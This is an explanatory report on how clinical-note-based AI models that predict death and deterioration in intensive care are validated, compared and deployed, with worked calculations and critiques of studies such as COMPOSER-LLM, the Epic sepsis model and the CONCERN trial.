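| Study of the effect on care | Whether decisions or outcomes improve | Whether another unit would see the same effect |

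### From old records to live patients

A predicted risk of death could inform several decisions, and each would need its own threshold. For example, a risk of 30 per cent could prompt a second senior opinion or a conversation with the family. Pacmed Critical, a Dutch tool certified under European safety rules, has a clearer purpose because doctors use it to decide when to discharge a patient to a ward. It uses structured data to estimate the risk that the patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving.

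de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested this tool on patients in Leiden. They left out 2,198 admissions that ended with a move to a medium care unit, where monitoring is comparable to intensive care. The results therefore say nothing about such moves, and doctors using the tool would need to know that.

The next step is to rebuild the input using only what the record system had stored by the chosen moment. This guards against label leakage and shows how many patients have any notes by then. Hospitals store the same information differently, so someone has to match the fields by hand. Amsterdam and Leiden used different record software, and de Hond and colleagues had slightly different lists of variables for the two hospitals. A text-based model would have the same problem with note types. If it was trained on nursing notes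 and the new hospital's nurses mostly tick boxes, it will get very little text.

Temporal validation is the easiest test of accuracy. For one test, de Hond and colleagues trained a new version of the model on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 and tested it on those from 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.79. They left out 2020 because Covid-19 had changed both the patients and their care. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the test therefore does not measure how well the model performs when patients or care change suddenly.

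The original model, trained in Amsterdam, was also externally validated on the same 2018 and 2019 patients in Leiden. Its AUROC was 0.78 in Amsterdam and 0.72 in Leiden. A model trained in Leiden reached 0.79 on these patients, so they were not harder to predict. The Amsterdam model fitted them less well, although both hospitals are Dutch referral centres with patients of similar age and sex.

Local validation repeats the check at the hospital that plans to use the model, and it usually includes recalibration. The hospital should recalibrate on one group of patients and check the result on a later one. In Leiden, the calibration slope and intercept after recalibration were 1 and 0, the ideal values, at every stage of the study. This result would be expected if the team fitted and checked the recalibration on the same patients.

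In a silent trial, the model runs on every new patient but clinicians do not see the output. This is the first test of the live software, so it can reveal faults that tests on old records miss, such as reports that are still drafts when the model runs. It also shows how many flags clinicians would have to handle. A model that flags 215 of 1,000 patients, as in the earlier example, would raise about three flags a week in a unit with 690 admissions a year, if it made one prediction per patient. A model that recalculates every hour could raise many more. Because nobody acts on the predictions during the trial, they cannot change who dies, so predicted and observed deaths can be compared more cleanly than after launch.

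To find out whether the predictions improve care, researchers have to compare clinicians who see them with clinicians who do not. A doctor who sees them for half of their patients may treat the other half differently too, so it is often better to randomise whole units than individual patients. Deaths alone are a poor measure, because a study would need about 27,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10 to 9 per cent, and more if it randomised units. Most studies will also have to measure what staff did, such as how soon a senior doctor saw a flagged patient.

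### How many patients does a test need?

The simplest check of calibration divides the number of observed deaths by the number the model predicted. The ratio is 1 if the model is right on average, but it also varies by chance. If a share p of n patients die, the 95 per cent margin either side of the ratio is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √((1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

Rearranging this gives the number of patients needed for a chosen margin:

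n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × margin²)

In a unit where 10 per cent of patients die, a test needs about 3,460 admissions to estimate the death rate to within 10 per cent of its value (between 9 and 11 per cent) with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation is n = 3.84 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01), where n is the number of admissions.

| Death rate | Admissions for a margin of 10 per cent | Admissions for a margin of 20 per cent |
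|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,300 | 1,820 |
| 10% | 3,460 | 860 |
| 20% | 1,540 | 380 |

The number of deaths matters most. A margin of 10 per cent requires about 310 to 365 deaths in all three rows.

The study by Dam and colleagues included 10,092 patients from the 20-bed unit at Maasstad hospital in Rotterdam over nearly 15 years, or about 690 a year. At that rate, a unit would take five years to admit 3,460 patients. A hospital can use past patients instead of waiting, but the oldest notes may predate its current templates or its AI scribe. The test would then precisely measure the model's performance on a style of note that is no longer written.

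Checking how well a model ranks patients by risk takes fewer patients than checking whether it predicts the right number of deaths. With 1,000 patients and 100 deaths, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, while the ratio of observed to predicted deaths has a margin of 19 per cent. Training a new model takes far more patients. Dam and colleagues calculated that they needed between 7,300 and 8,800 for a model with 52 structured variables, so a small unit that finds a poor ranking usually cannot fix it by retraining alone.

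Suppose a small unit has 300 admissions in a year. The model predicts 30 deaths and 21 occur, so the ratio is 0.70, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.46 to 1.06. The unit cannot tell whether the model overestimates risk. It still has several useful options:

- It can look for gross errors. A few weeks or months of data would expose risks inflated by balanced training, for example.
- It can agree on a shared test with similar units, as long as each unit also reports its own numbers.
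- It can accept a margin of 20 per cent, state it openly, and adjust only the average risk instead of fitting a more flexible correction.
- It can use the model only to decide whom a senior doctor sees first. That requires a good ranking but not accurate percentages, so staff would not see the percentages.

### Is acting on the flags better than doing without them?

AUROC and calibration do not show whether a model is worth using. Net benefit comes closer, because it puts correct and false flags on one scale. The threshold sets the exchange rate. A team that acts at a risk of 20 per cent accepts four false flags for each correct one, so each false flag costs a quarter of what a correct one gains:

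net benefit = (correct flags ÷ patients) − (false flags ÷ patients) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

For the earlier example with 1,000 patients, 80 correct flags and 135 false ones, this gives 0.080 − 0.135 × 0.25 = 0.046 per patient. Flagging everyone would give 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125, and flagging nobody gives 0. The model is therefore better than either policy, and its value is the same as making 46 correct flags and no false ones among the 1,000 patients.

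The same calculation can measure how much the notes add. If the model without notes gives 76 correct flags and 140 false ones, its net benefit is 0.041. The notes then add about 0.005, which is equivalent to five more correct flags per 1,000 patients. The hospital can weigh that against the cost of processing the text and maintaining the software.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the risk threshold for flagging a patient. It does this for each model and for two simple policies, flagging every patient and flagging none. This is useful because clinicians disagree about how many false flags are acceptable. A model is worth considering only if its curve is the highest across the thresholds that clinicians would use.

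Net benefit also falls when the predicted percentages are wrong, even if the model ranks patients well. In the brain haemorrhage study by Kuo and colleagues, GPT-5.3 ranked patients fairly well, though not as well as the trained model. At a threshold of 50 per cent, each false flag cancels one correct flag. Among 435 patients, the trained model made 50 correct and 17 false flags, for a net benefit of 0.076. GPT-5.3 made 83 correct and 154 false flags, for a net benefit of −0.163, which is worse than the zero from flagging nobody.

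In Leiden, the retrained Pacmed Critical model had a net benefit of 0.035 at a 5 per cent threshold, 0.015 at 10 per cent and 0.005 at 20 per cent, and it did better than the original model at nearly all relevant thresholds. De Hond and colleagues describe the 0.035 as a net reduction of 3.5 percentage points in readmissions or deaths, but that would be true only if keeping a flagged patient in intensive care always prevented the event. Net benefit measures how well a model picks out patients, and only a study of care can show how much keeping them in intensive care helps.

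### What a text-based model has to beat

A new model should face four rivals, on the same patients and at the same prediction time.

- **A severity score.** This is the easiest rival to beat. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed models for adults with sepsis, nearly all based on structured data. In 17 comparisons from nine studies, the AI model's AUROC was higher than the best severity score's by a median of 0.108. The differences ranged from 0.203 in the model's favour to 0.013 in favour of APACHE II.
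- **A strong model built on structured data.** It should include treatments as well as vital signs and laboratory results.
- **The clinicians' own estimate.** The silent trial is a good time to collect it. A doctor or nurse writes down a percentage at the prediction time, without seeing the model's. If the model is no better, it may still help at night or when senior staff are absent, but the hospital should then test it for that purpose.
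- **The same model without notes.** The developers should retrain this version. If they only blank out the text in the finished model, it gets a kind of input that it may rarely have met in training, and the notes can look more valuable than they are.

All four comparisons should include patients who have no notes yet.

### Stress tests for the text

A validation on ordinary notes may not show how a model behaves when the notes change. Developers can find out by altering the text of past patients and running the unchanged model again:

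- They can remove one type of note at a time, then all of them. A model like *ISeeU2*, which treated blank space as a sign of survival, might predict a lower risk just because the notes were late.
- They can reword the notes without changing the facts. The small model that graded eye disease did much worse in such a test. Clinicians should check a sample of the reworded notes for lost details.
- They can delete mentions of treatment limits, such as resuscitation orders and comfort care, and measure how far the predicted risk drops.
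- They can give each patient the notes of another patient of similar age. If the predictions barely change, the model is making little use of the text.

The AUROC can stay nearly the same even when rewording the notes changes the results for individual patients. Suppose a model flags 215 of 1,000 patients from the original notes and 220 from the reworded ones. If only 190 patients are in both groups, 25 have lost their flag and 30 have gained one, so rewording changed the result for 55 patients. The hospital should set a limit on the number of changed results before the test, then count them. If the model is a general-purpose language model, the hospital should first run the original notes through it twice, because some answers may differ even when the text is the same.

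### What the guidelines ask for

Five guidelines cover different parts of this work, and none of them certifies a model.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of 27 main items for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers are expected to name the model's intended users and its place in care, justify the number of patients, and describe how the test setting differs from the training setting. They are also expected to explain how staff should handle poor or missing input, which for a text-based model includes a patient without notes. The checklist does not prescribe how to do the testing, so a paper can meet every item and still describe a weak model.

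*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends this to language models, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Researchers should report the model's name and version, the prompts and settings, the dates of the oldest and newest text used, and how they obtained probabilities and chose thresholds. If the model is closed, they should also give the date they ran it. These details would let a hospital check whether a published result applies to the version it can buy, but the hospital could not repeat the test if the supplier has withdrawn the version tested.

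PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, in four areas: participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. Many text-based models would fail several of these questions. One is whether the predictors were available at the intended time of use, which rules out discharge summaries. Others are whether the researchers avoided data leakage and whether they recalibrated a model after training it on balanced data. The tool can be strict. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* rated a whole area as high risk if the answer to any of its questions was "no" or "probably no".

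DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, list 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, with an emphasis on safety and how people use the system. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, starts with current standard practice and the system's intended users and intended effect on patients.

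IMPACT, the newest of the five, is specific to critical care, but it evaluates written advice, not predictions. It has 21 subitems in six areas (integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness). The subitems include whether the advice is accurate, states uncertainty and puts urgent actions first. Yeh, Shih and colleagues developed it with 58 experts from 12 countries and regions (*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, 2026). Of the 42 experts who voted on the final version, 25 were from Taiwan.

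None of IMPACT's 21 subitems compares stated probabilities with outcomes. A chatbot could explain its reasoning well, acknowledge uncertainty and get a good score while predicting an 80 per cent risk of death for patients of whom 40 per cent die. Yeh and colleagues have not yet linked the scores to patient outcomes. IMPACT may be suitable for assessing the explanation a language model writes around a risk figure, but the figure needs the tests above.

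### How often do researchers run these tests?

In 2020, Fleuren and colleagues reviewed 172 articles about AI in critical care. According to ICU Management & Practice (2025), 5 per cent of the articles included external validation, 1 per cent tested a system in real time, and none described a system ready for use. De Hond and colleagues cite another count: fewer than 11 per cent of prediction models for intensive care had been externally validated.

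Mazza and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2026 and found 75 studies of AI models that predict death or other outcomes in adult intensive care patients with sepsis:

| What the study reported | Studies out of 75 |
|---|---|
| External validation | 27 |
| Prospective evaluation | 3 |
| Calibration | 38 |
| Decision curve or another measure of clinical usefulness | 37 |
| High risk of bias, mostly from the analysis | 45 |

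External validation seems more common than in 2020, although the two reviews covered different kinds of study. Testing on live patients is still rare. The 27 external validations are also less independent than they look, because 69 of the 75 studies used data from the Boston hospital and 26 used eICU, often as the external test. Text-based models cannot be tested on eICU, because it has no notes.

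External test results also vary with the dataset. In one study from the review, a model that predicted death within 28 days for patients with sepsis and liver injury had an AUROC of 0.880 on MIMIC-III, the older Boston database, and 0.697 on eICU. If the researchers had reported only the MIMIC-III result, the model could have looked successful.

### Is one external success enough?

Dam and colleagues tested each of their structured-data models at the other Dutch hospitals in their study. The model from OLVG, a teaching hospital in Amsterdam, had an AUROC of 0.705 at both Maasstad in Rotterdam and Amsterdam University Medical Center. The local model had an AUROC of 0.709 at Maasstad and 0.765 at Amsterdam University Medical Center. Comparing the OLVG model with the local models showed that Amsterdam University Medical Center would have lost accuracy by using it, which the external scores alone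 could not show.

Training on data from more than one hospital did not remove the problem. A model trained on OLVG and Maasstad patients together reached 0.711 at the university hospital. The gaps shrank when the team excluded heart surgery patients, whose care differs between hospitals, so this group accounted for much of the loss.

The main argument against testing a model at every hospital is the expense. Dam and colleagues point out that adapting a model to each hospital takes time and money, and that small hospitals may not have enough data. If a model has stayed accurate at several hospitals with different patients, there is good reason to expect it to work at a new one, and a smaller local test may be enough. But one good result is weak evidence, and Collins and colleagues go further, arguing that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model."

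The case for testing at every site is stronger for text-based models in intensive care, because notes as well as patients differ between hospitals and few external validations exist. Each site should at least rebuild the model's input, compare predicted with observed deaths as precisely as its data allow, and run a silent trial. Hospitals that buy the same model would each need to do these checks, but they could share the protocol, the software and the clinicians who read the reworded notes.

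## What happened when such systems ran in real hospitals?

Few systems that use clinical notes have run on live patients. Most published results come from emergency departments and general wards, and they concern sepsis or sudden deterioration more often than death.

### A language model for the uncertain cases

The University of California San Diego (UCSD) already had a sepsis model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments. It is a neural network that uses structured data to estimate every hour the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model that processes the notes. They tested the combination, COMPOSER-LLM, in the same two departments. It works in four steps:

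1. COMPOSER gives the patient a score. Above 0.75 an alarm goes off at once, and below 0.5 nothing happens.
2. For scores in between, software searches all the notes since admission for about 50 signs, such as fever, jaundice or low urine output. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model running in the hospital's own cloud system, answers whether each sign is present. It answers three times, and the majority counts.
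3. A formula uses these answers to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can mimic it, such as heart failure, a blood clot in the lung or alcohol withdrawal.
4. The alarm goes off if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest conditions and the notes contain a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The formula is a form of Bayes' rule. It starts with how common a condition is and multiplies that by how often patients with the condition have each sign:

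likelihood of a condition ∝ share of patients with it × chance of sign 1 given the condition × chance of sign 2 given the condition × …

Suppose 10 per cent of patients have sepsis and 15 per cent have heart failure. Fever occurs in 70 per cent of the sepsis patients and 10 per cent of the heart failure patients, and low blood pressure occurs in 50 and 30 per cent respectively. For a patient with both signs, the score for sepsis is 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.035 and the score for heart failure is 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0045, so sepsis ranks higher. Multiplying this way overstates the evidence when the two signs usually occur together, but the alarm depends only on the ranking.

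The language model extracts facts and does not estimate risk. When the team instead asked it directly whether the patient had sepsis, the system's sensitivity was only 34.4 per cent and its positive predictive value was 35.1 per cent.

### How many false alarms did the notes remove?

The study covered 2,500 emergency visits, 1,746 from late 2023 and 754 from a silent trial in May and June 2024. The abstract presents the 2023 results as if they came from all 2,500 visits, but they come only from those between October and December 2023. The team used the September visits to tune the system.

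| Test | System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| October to December 2023 | COMPOSER-LLM | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Silent trial, 2024 | COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Silent trial, 2024 | COMPOSER-LLM | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

In a 20-bed unit full of patients like these, the 2023 rates amount to about 18 false alarms a day from COMPOSER alone and four from COMPOSER-LLM. COMPOSER-LLM missed less than one more case per 100 sepsis patients than COMPOSER alone in 2023, and no more in the silent trial. COMPOSER alone raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.6, but the team set COMPOSER-LLM to start considering patients at 0.5, so the extra sepsis patients it catches make up for those it wrongly clears.

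The sensitivity figures are too high for emergency patients in general, because the study included only patients who had at least one COMPOSER score above 0.5 and so left out anyone who developed sepsis without reaching that score. An alarm at 0.5 without a language model would have flagged nearly every patient in the study, with or without sepsis. Checking the notes therefore lowered sensitivity, and the 28 per cent of sepsis cases that COMPOSER-LLM missed in 2023 were probably patients whose notes did not support an alarm or had not arrived yet.

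The positive predictive value also looks better than it should, because the team used different rules to count correct and false alarms. An alarm for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the five most likely conditions, but an alarm for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. If it ranked third, a nurse could have to deal with an alarm that was missing from the false-alarm figures. The paper does not report results with the same rule for both, so part of the rise from about 25 to 58 per cent may come from this difference in counting.

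During the silent trial, the software drew data from live records every hour, using whatever text was there, including unfinished notes. Its accuracy was about the same as on the 2023 records, but the trial had only 139 sepsis patients, so the true sensitivity could easily be eight points higher or lower than measured. The language model ran only about ten times a day, so computing costs were small. The software could not raise an alarm for a patient with an uncertain score until at least one suitable note or imaging report existed, which could delay warnings for new arrivals.

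Two physicians from the study team then reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alarms. They agreed that bacterial infection was suspected in 31 cases (62 per cent) when the alarm went off. In the abstract, Shashikumar and colleagues write that 62 per cent "had bacterial infections", which the review did not establish. When the risk score is uncertain, the alarm goes off only if the notes also mention a suspected bacterial infection, so the review partly confirms that the language model found what clinicians had already written. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert, but a doctor who has already written down the suspicion may learn little from it.

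### After the alarms went live

UCSD switched its live alerts from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the 20 months before the switch with the eight months after. The main measure, the share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected", fell from 25–30 per cent to 18–22 per cent. This was a larger drop than a statistical model predicted from the season, the number of visits and patients' other illnesses. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this could be due to chance.

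The COMPOSER-LLM evaluation had no comparison group running at the same time, so a change in staff, training or sepsis policy in August 2024 could have had the same effect. The measure, how often clinicians said "no infection suspected", also favours the new system. COMPOSER-LLM checks the notes for a suspected infection before it raises most of its uncertain alarms, so clinicians would say this less often even if the alarms gave them no new information.

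Alerts rose from about 127 a month before the switch (2,539 in total) to about 247 a month after it (1,978 in total). If the reported percentages apply evenly, clinicians dismissed roughly 35 alerts a month before and 50 after. The departments may have been busier, or the way of counting alerts may have changed, but these figures do not show that the workload fell. The comparison did not measure deaths or other patient outcomes. An earlier study at UCSD linked COMPOSER to a 17 per cent relative fall in deaths from sepsis, but that version did not use notes.

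The same research group has applied the idea to inpatients. *Data for: DETERIO-LLM* (Ghanbari, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model processes the notes only when a structured-data model gives a borderline risk of deterioration. In a test on past records of 1,000 UCSD inpatients, 46 of whom deteriorated, the system removed 46.5 per cent of the false alerts in the borderline range, and 30.6 per cent of its flags were correct. The reported F1 score of 37.3 per cent implies a sensitivity of about 48 per cent, so it missed about half of the patients who deteriorated. The study did not run the system live, and the test patients came from the developers' own hospitals.

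NYUTron, an older language model trained on notes from one New York health system, was deployed more fully but evaluated less thoroughly. It predicted five outcomes there, including death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023) reports AUROCs from 0.787 to 0.949 across the five tasks and a full deployment in a prospective single-arm trial. The trial had no comparison group, so it could show whether the predictions worked on current patients but not whether they improved patients' outcomes.

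### The Epic sepsis model and the burden of alarms

The most widely known failure in live use involved the first version of the Epic sepsis model, which used structured data, not notes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that earlier researchers found a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a positive predictive value of 12 per cent among admitted patients at the usual alert thresholds. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would flag 33, along with about 240 patients without it. Hospitals were already using the model when these results came out.

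The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives two possible causes. The new patients may have differed from those in the training data, which made the model less accurate. Or the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous to handle, since more than a quarter of the patients admitted in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

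In the study by Wong and colleagues, the second version of Epic's model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients, ranked patients by risk much better than the first. But its accuracy varied widely between the four health systems, few of its flags were correct, and the alert burden was high. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the model locally and silence repeat alerts.

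The apparent burden of false alerts depends heavily on how researchers count them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the second version in two ways. Counting each hospital stay once gave an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Counting each prediction separately gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a positive predictive value of about 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A patient who stays above the threshold all day without developing sepsis counts as one mistake in the first calculation and many in the second. The second calculation is closer to what a nurse experiences, unless the hospital silences repeat alerts.

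COMPOSER-LLM's results count each visit once, so its 58 per cent should be compared with 14.5 per cent, not 4. Even that comparison is loose, because COMPOSER-LLM ran only in emergency departments, gave no further alarms for six hours after each one and used the uneven counting rule. Its rate of false alarms per patient-hour is more useful to a hospital planning staff time, and more papers should report this rate.

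### Nurses' concern as a warning signal

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) is the only system here that researchers have tested in a randomised trial for its effect on deaths. It is based on the idea that worried nurses check patients more often than the rules require, and that the extra entries appear in the record before vital signs become abnormal.

Despite its name, the system depends mostly on patterns of documentation. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) lists the inputs to an earlier version. That version counted how often and when nurses recorded vital signs, added comments, gave medication on request or withheld a scheduled dose, but it did not use the vital signs' values. Software also searched the text of nursing notes for 21 kinds of content, such as "general concern", abnormal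 mental state and chest pain. *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2025), which summarises the published trial, describes the text as "a small additional signal". The trial therefore cannot show that the notes helped, even though the system used them.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 units, including 21 intensive care units, in four American hospitals (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*). In half of the units, every nurse and doctor saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, updated hourly. The other half worked as usual. The hospitals belonged to two health systems, and the researchers had trained the model at one and validated it at the other, so the trial did not test it in a new health system.

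The icon did not interrupt anyone. According to the trial plan, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), the team set the colours so that 2 to 3 per cent of patients would have a red icon and 20 to 25 per cent a yellow one. In a 20-bed unit, that means four or five yellow icons at a time and a red one about half the time.

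The trial included 60,893 hospital stays between 2020 and 2022. The hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours CONCERN.

| What happened first | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |
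| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84, could be chance |
| Discharged alive without any of these | 30,754 (93.1%) | 25,521 (91.6%) | 1.11 |

The risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 47 per cent), which NEJM Journal Watch calculates as one death avoided for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as staff acting earlier. They also report that stays were 11.2 per cent shorter, but their ratio (0.914) and the average stays of 6.6 and 7.2 days both imply a reduction of about 9 per cent.

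The table may undercount deaths. In each group, its five rows add up to the number of stays, so each stay seems to be counted only once, under the first thing that happened. If so, a patient who went to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer, not a death. Moving more patients to intensive care could then lower the number of recorded deaths even if no more patients survived.

The extra transfers probably do not explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so more than half of the gap in deaths would remain even if every extra transferred patient had died. A smaller share of the CONCERN group also had any of the four events (6.9 per cent against 8.4 per cent). But the reduction of a third may not apply to all deaths in hospital. An analysis of every death, including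 those that followed another event, would show whether it does.

The trial's exclusions may also have biased its results. It left out anyone who had a "do not resuscitate" order, comfort care or palliative care before one of the outcomes. This keeps expected deaths out of the comparison, but a red icon could also prompt a conversation about the goals of treatment. If more patients in the CONCERN units then chose to limit treatment, more of those likely to die would have been excluded from that group, making its death rate look lower. Patients in the usual-care group also had slightly more long-term illness at the start, but adjusting for this and other factors hardly changed the hazard ratio for death.

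Rossetti and colleagues give no separate result for the 21 intensive care units. They adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, but that does not show whether the icon helped there. The rise in unplanned transfers can only come from the wards, because a patient already in intensive care cannot be transferred to it. There is also reason to expect a weaker effect in intensive care, because nurses there check every patient frequently and an extra check stands out less than on a ward.

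### Does the approach work in intensive care and at other hospitals?

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual framework for prediction models of patient deterioration*, tested the idea behind CONCERN, though not CONCERN itself, on intensive care patients from the 208 hospitals in eICU. They trained a new logistic regression at some of the hospitals and applied it unchanged to the others. The model used only nurses' documentation patterns, because eICU has no notes. When they split the data by patient, the AUPRC was 0.10, close to the 0.093 of an earlier study. The AUPRC was at least 0.10 at 94 per cent of the test hospitals. This is good evidence that the patterns mean something similar in many hospitals, but the model did worse at some, and the researchers recommend checking it locally.

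The accuracy is modest, however. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) predicted death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead in a follow-up on the same database, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*. Documentation counts alone had an AUROC of 0.67, the same as a simple early warning score based on vital signs. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.71. The positive predictive value was 26 per cent for the combination, 19 per cent for the counts alone and 12 per cent for the score alone. Patients who deteriorated had more heart rate recordings than the others (an average of 37.5 against 24.7), but no more notes.

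Even these figures may be too high, because both studies counted back 12 hours from death, cardiac arrest or discharge. This is a form of label leakage, since patients about to be discharged probably needed fewer checks.

### What the live systems have in common

None of the live sepsis or deterioration systems relies on notes alone. COMPOSER-LLM uses structured data for clear cases and turns to notes only for uncertain ones, while CONCERN uses notes as a small addition. DETERIO-LLM, run on past records, takes the same approach. Giving notes a limited role reduces the harm when they are late or missing and keeps computing costs down. Success in such a system is therefore weak evidence of how well a model that predicts death mainly from text would work.

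The developers also ran the tests, in health systems whose data or staff they knew. That is a sensible place to start, but UCSD has not shown that its language model, list of signs or thresholds would work with another hospital's notes. Besides building a model, the CONCERN team trained staff, recruited champions in the units and put the score on a screen that the whole care team already used, so a hospital that copies only the algorithm should not expect the trial's results. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, similarly notes that the benefit of warning systems on wards may depend on the entire chain from measurement to response.

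As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given intensive care clinicians a risk of death based on their notes and measured whether patients did better. CONCERN comes closest because it included intensive care units, used some text and counted deaths, but it predicted deterioration in general and did not report intensive care results separately. NYUTron predicted death from notes, but its live trial had no comparison group. For COMPOSER-LLM, the only finding so far is that emergency clinicians dismiss a smaller share of its alarms.

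## How can a prediction harm patients by being acted on?

A predicted risk of death can change how staff treat a patient, and so whether the patient dies, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to explain why a model can alter the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it.

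Suppose a model gives 100 intensive care patients a 90 per cent risk of death, but 30 of them would survive with full treatment. Staff withdraw life support from 50 of the patients, chosen at random, and all 50 die. Of the other 50, 35 die and 15 survive. In total 85 patients die, 15 more than with full treatment, and a model that was wrong by 20 percentage points now seems to be wrong by only 5. If w is the share of patients whose treatment staff withdraw, the death rate is:

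observed death rate = w + (1 − w) × 0.70

When w is two-thirds, the rate is exactly 90 per cent and the model looks perfect. The prediction is self-fulfilling because acting on it helps to make it come true.

### Deaths that follow a decision

Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to limit treatment. Among patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest, the most common cause of death is withdrawal of life support because doctors expect a poor neurological outcome, according to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*. In the local records used for *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, 182 of 321 patients admitted after an arrest outside hospital died in hospital, 68 of them after life support was withdrawn for this reason.

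Decisions to limit life-sustaining treatment can come early. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* reports 510 such decisions, made at a median of two days, among patients resuscitated with the help of an artificial heart and lung. Staff made 59 per cent of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome.

When doctors stop life support because of a poor prognosis, nobody finds out if the prognosis was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose doctors and family stop life support because tests suggest severe brain damage. The decision may be reasonable, but his death does not show whether he would have woken if life support had continued.

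Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often patients like Hans might have recovered. Of 2,391 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest at one American centre, 1,431 died in circumstances that left it unclear whether they could have recovered. Staff had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest. Small groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed every case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

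In 36 per cent of cases, all the reviewers put the chance of recovery below 1 per cent. In 16 per cent, all put it at 1 per cent or higher, and in the remaining 48 per cent they disagreed. The paper's headline figure, that 64 per cent of these patients had a chance of recovery, includes every case in which at least one reviewer chose 1 per cent or more. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the share falls to 14 per cent. The reviewers knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

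A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake, but half of the withdrawals of life-sustaining treatment for poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours. Some patients may therefore have had treatment withdrawn before they had time to wake.

Some evidence points the other way. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a unit that usually observes patients for at least seven days before deciding whether to continue treatment. Some patients there stayed on treatment despite poor test results and left hospital still unconscious. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries. This supports careful prognosis after a long wait more strongly than it supports decisions on the second day.

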